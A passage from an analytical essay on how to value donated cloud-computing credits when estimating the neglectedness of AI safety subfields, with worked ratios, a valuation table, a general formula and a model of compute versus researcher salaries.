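Several figures in the worked case already allow for unused hours. The cash-equivalent value of $270,000 excludes the 100,000 GPU-hours that expired, so multiplying it by the 60 percent utilization rate would remove those hours twice and give $162,000. Multiplying again by the ratio of market price to list price would reduce the figure to $101,250 and count the price adjustment twice, because the cash-equivalent value is already based on market prices.

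The same warning applies to the UK value of $200,000 and the idle running cost of $30,000, because both cover only the hours the nonprofit used. The $625,000 for the whole credit at market price still needs the adjustment, because it includes the hours that expired.

An analyst who borrows a ratio also needs to know what it is a share of. In the worked case, the cash-equivalent value is 27 percent of the credit's face value, 45 percent of the hours used at list price and 72 percent of the same hours at market price. Each percentage gives $270,000 when multiplied by the matching figure. If a company reports that researchers spent $600,000 of credit, the right ratio is 45 percent.

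These ratios describe one invented nonprofit and are not discounts for the whole field.

### The effect on neglectedness

Suppose a subfield of AI safety receives $20 million a year in cash and $10 million in credits at face value. The next table values those credits using the ratios from the worked case. Its last column shows the value of an extra dollar, assuming that this value is inversely proportional to the total and equals 1.00 when the credits count at face value.

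| Basis | Credits | Total | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | $10.0M | $30.0M | 1.00 |
| Hours used at market price | $3.75M | $23.75M | 1.26 |
| Cash-equivalent value | $2.7M | $22.7M | 1.32 |
| Idle running cost | $0.3M | $20.3M | 1.48 |

An extra dollar appears to achieve almost one and a half times as much when the analyst values the credits at idle running cost instead of face value. Most of that change comes from replacing face value with the market price of the hours used. Going from market price to cash-equivalent value makes much less difference, so an analyst with little time should look for price and usage data before estimating what recipients would have bought.

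The choice of valuation can change which subfield looks more neglected. Suppose a second subfield of similar importance receives $25 million in cash and no credits. With credits counted at face value, the first subfield has $30 million and looks less neglected. If the analyst counts only the hours used, at market price, the first has $23.75 million and looks more neglected, so a donor who gives to the more neglected subfield would choose the first instead of the second.

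For AI safety as a whole, the effect is small. The AWS ceiling of $6.7 million is about 1.2 percent of the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025. Adding it at full face value would lower the estimated value of an extra dollar by about 1 percent. On the same assumption, the expected growth in cash from 2025 to 2026 would lower that value by more than two-thirds. If the worked case's 37.5 percent ratio held, the field would have needed about $96 million in credits, 14 times the AWS ceiling, for the choice of valuation to change the 2025 total by 10 percent.

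Credits matter more in a narrower total. The £5 million in AWS credits equals a third of the Alignment Project's launch fund. Transformer also estimated that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The maximum AWS contribution is more than half of that. Valuing credits carefully is therefore much more important when comparing technical alignment with other kinds of safety work than when comparing AI safety with global health.

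In general, the effect depends on how large the credits are compared with the cash. If a field has cash *C* and credits with a face value of *G*, and the analyst counts them at a fraction *r* of face value, the estimated value of an extra dollar rises by this factor:

(C + G) ÷ (C + rG)

With $20 million in cash, $10 million in credits and a fraction of 3 percent, the factor is 30 ÷ 20.3, or 1.48. If the field had only $5 million in cash, the factor would be 15 ÷ 5.3, or 2.83.

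### When computing cannot replace researchers

This calculation treats a dollar of computing and a dollar of salary as interchangeable, but a research group cannot pay an engineer with GPU time.

Suppose each researcher in the first subfield costs $200,000 a year and can make good use of $50,000 of computing at market price. Without credits, each researcher would need $250,000, so the subfield's $20 million in cash would support 80 people. At the worked case's price ratio, $10 million in credits would buy computing worth $6.25 million at market price. That is enough for 125 researchers, so the subfield could spend all its cash on salaries and hire 100.

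Now a donor adds $1 million in cash. With the credits, the subfield can grow from 100 researchers to 105, because it already has computing for the extra five. Without the credits, it has to pay for computing as well and can grow only from 80 to 84. The workforce grows by 5 percent either way, so if progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, the extra $1 million achieves the same in both cases. The credits have made the subfield more productive without making further cash less valuable, and the total that matters to the donor is the $20 million in cash. An analyst who used $30 million would predict an increase of only 3.3 percent.

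In this example, an extra $1 million in credits would achieve nothing until the subfield had hired more people. In a field with plenty of money for staff but too few GPUs, more credits would help, but more money for salaries would not.

The Alignment Project probably funds both kinds of group, since its grants cover mathematics and economics as well as the training of AI models. A funder can find out which kind an applicant is by asking how it would spend another $100,000. If most applicants would hire someone, the funder should judge how neglected AI safety is mainly by the cash total. If most would rent GPUs, donated computing belongs in the total too, because it meets the same need as the funder's money.
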